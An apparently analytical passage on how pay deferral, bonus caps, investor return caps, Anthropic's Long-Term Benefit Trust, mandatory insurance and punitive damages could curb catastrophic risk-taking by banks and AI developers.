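How well deferring bonuses works depends on how quickly a bad strategy fails. If a strategy has a 5 percent chance of ruining the bank each year, the chance of ruin is 34 percent within eight years and 19 percent within four. In October 2025, British regulators cut senior bankers' wait for their full bonus from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

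American rules on taking back pay are much narrower. The US securities regulator's Rule 10D-1 (SEC, 2022) makes listed companies that correct a material error in their accounts recover the incentive pay executives received because of the error over the previous three financial years. The rule may discourage executives from inflating profits, but it doesn't cover firm-ending gambles or catastrophes. An executive who reports profits accurately and then ruins the company with a reckless bet owes nothing under it.

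Longer delays don't reliably make banks safer either, according to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021). In their model, bankers take large risks because shareholders pay them to. The shareholders can borrow cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue the bank. Delaying bonuses makes bankers more expensive to motivate, but it encourages caution only if it adds more to the cost of a bold banker than to the cost of a careful one. If a rule adds $1 million to the cost of the bold banker and $2 million to the cost of the careful one, shareholders have another reason to prefer the bold one.

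Hoffmann and colleagues found that moderate delays in pay reliably reduce risk only when bankers have good offers elsewhere, and that very long delays always backfire. They would first make shareholders fund more of the bank with their own money, so that shareholders fear losses and write pay contracts that discourage risk.

British banks did change other parts of their pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, studied six large banks from 2014 to 2019. In 2016, regulators lengthened the minimum delay for some senior staff from three years to five or seven. Those bankers' total pay then rose more than their colleagues'. Some banks had been holding back slightly more of each bonus than the rules required, and this extra amount nearly halved for the affected bankers. Promotions or other new rules might explain part of the rise in pay.

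Britain and the European Union also capped bonuses in 2014, normally at a banker's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when bonuses came close to the higher limit, banks raised fixed pay instead. This weakened the other rules too, because banks can't claw back fixed pay.

There is some evidence that Britain's pay rules made banks safer as a whole. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after Britain introduced its pay code in 2010, systemic risk rose less at British banks than at other British firms. More of the banks' chief executives also left voluntarily, so the rules may have driven away some good leaders.

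Britain dropped the bonus cap in October 2023, while the EU kept it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) describes a University of Houston study comparing British and EU banks. Top managers' pay rose about 17 percent more at the British banks, mostly through bonuses and other variable pay. British banks also borrowed more, and their shares moved more with the market, but their risk of extreme losses did not rise significantly. This fits Armstrong and Vashishtha's finding that convex pay, which rewards gains more than it penalizes losses, mainly encourages market-wide risk.

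The banks' shares also did not gain value without the cap, so the cap probably hadn't stopped bankers from taking many risks that were good for shareholders. But a year or two of data can't show much about disasters that happen once in several decades.

Bonus rules would barely affect the founders of AI companies, whose wealth is mostly in shares they have held for years. A rule with a similar effect on founders would stop them from selling most of their shares until several years after they leave. This would be stricter than the five-year waits at Bear Stearns and Lehman, and founders would lose more if their firm collapsed. But it would also make cautious founders more likely to refuse risks worth taking.

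### Limiting what leaders and investors can gain

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but capped investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

A cap on investors' returns can discourage gambles by limiting what the best result pays. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and expects to get back $600 million from a safe plan. A bold plan has a one in five chance of returning $5 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the bold plan is worth $1 billion on average, so a risk-neutral investor prefers it. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the bold plan pays at most $1 billion and is worth $200 million on average, so the investor prefers the safe plan.

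A cap on financial gains works just as well if failure would kill everyone, because it reduces the gain instead of adding to the loss. But it makes no difference to a gamble whose best result is below the cap, and it doesn't limit fame or power. It also makes it harder to raise money for projects that are very unlikely to succeed but would be extremely valuable if they did. And a company has the strongest reason to remove the cap when it expects to exceed it.

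A chief executive who owns no shares in the firm, like Sam Altman, has one fewer motive to rush ahead despite the risk of catastrophe, but also lacks a financial reason to prevent a loss that would destroy the firm. Owning no shares does little to discourage useful risk-taking if the leader cares about the work, though a leader who mainly wants a quiet life might avoid good risks as well as bad ones.

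The Anthropic founders' promise to give most of their wealth away may not change their attitude to risk. Suppose a leader with logarithmic utility gives away 80 percent of their wealth and cares only about what is left. A gamble that would have doubled or halved their wealth will still double or halve what they keep, so they make the same choices. If they care about the charities too, they may become bolder. The founders' incentives would change more if they gave their shares away immediately and the charities sold them, because the founders would then no longer gain from a rise in the share price and would lose less if the company failed.

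### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to give control to people who don't profit from its success. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and can remove them. Anthropic says the trustees are meant to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. They have no vote on most other matters and can't order the company to delay a model. But they could replace directors until the board had a majority willing to delay it or to dismiss the chief executive.

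Anthropic's board has some legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's work, and its stated public purpose. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that courts usually defer to how directors strike that balance, and that outsiders can't sue if directors neglect their interests.

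It is also hard to hold the trustees to their task. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties, but this trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. According to the law review chapter, stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let an unsafe, profitable model through. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect each other. Research on companies owned by foundations suggests that they do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners, which is harder with a one-year term.

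The founders and staff can also overrule the trust if they act together, as Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus. Suppose the trust chose directors who imposed a delay that cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent. At the offer price, the founders would together lose about $14 billion and the staff about $23 billion, while the trustees would lose nothing.

This is close to what the law review chapter predicts. The chapter builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call public companies' tendency to give up social commitments over time "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company that it plans to make dirtier and more profitable. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. A board that wants to keep control may make the company dirtier before a bidder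 can.

OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but the chapter argues that the boards remained exposed to "superstakeholders," its term for staff and large technology partners with a share of future profits. AI companies depend unusually heavily on these groups because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce.

The main evidence is the revolt of November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft defeated its board. It shows that formal control may not be enough, but not that a similar structure would always fail. Overriding Anthropic's trustees could even make the company safer if the trustees were careless and the founders weren't. An override would also require the founders and staff to agree, so worried employees might refuse to take part.

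If the trust works, it can guard against both firm-ending losses and catastrophes, because it doesn't depend on what the leaders fear losing. The trustees might block useful projects, since they earn nothing from success. But they also lose no money if they do nothing, so they may be as likely to neglect their duties as to be too cautious.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Insurance can make a company pay for danger before an accident happens. In Shavell's example, an electric utility would not spend $800,000 on equipment to halve the 1 percent chance of a $2 billion accident, because it had only $100 million to lose. If the law made it insure the full $2 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million without the equipment and $10 million with it, so the utility would buy the equipment. A premium also reduces profits immediately, which matters to leaders who plan to sell their shares before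 anything goes wrong.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for the accident. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the utility had installed the equipment, the premium would be the same either way, and the utility would save $800,000 by not installing it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, require precautions and leave them to pay part of any loss. But insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or rewarded them for superficial compliance.

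Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects insurance to help most with huge accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. Unlike customers, bystanders can't make a company more careful by refusing to buy a faulty product. Trout proposes a law requiring the leading AI developers to insure against very large losses that ordinary policies exclude. One specialized insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The law would stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

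Insurance could cover losses large enough to destroy the firm, but the insurer would have to price accidents that have never happened. If it charged too much, developers would abandon useful models, and if it charged too little, they would take too much risk. It would have no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The precautions it required against smaller disasters might still make extinction less likely.

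Punitive damages could make companies pay for some of that remaining danger. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award them when an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, but that could easily have been far too large for it to cover. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion one. The average harm is $1.01 billion a year, but a company that can pay at most $1 trillion would expect to pay only $110 million a year. If the court added $90 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the expected payment would rise to the full $1.01 billion.

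This could discourage companies from risking even a catastrophe, because they would pay before it happened. It would also cost a leader with a large stake far more than most bonus rules could. But it works only if the dangerous practice is likely to cause a smaller accident first. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has seen, and if they greatly overestimated it, companies would give up useful projects as well as dangerous ones.
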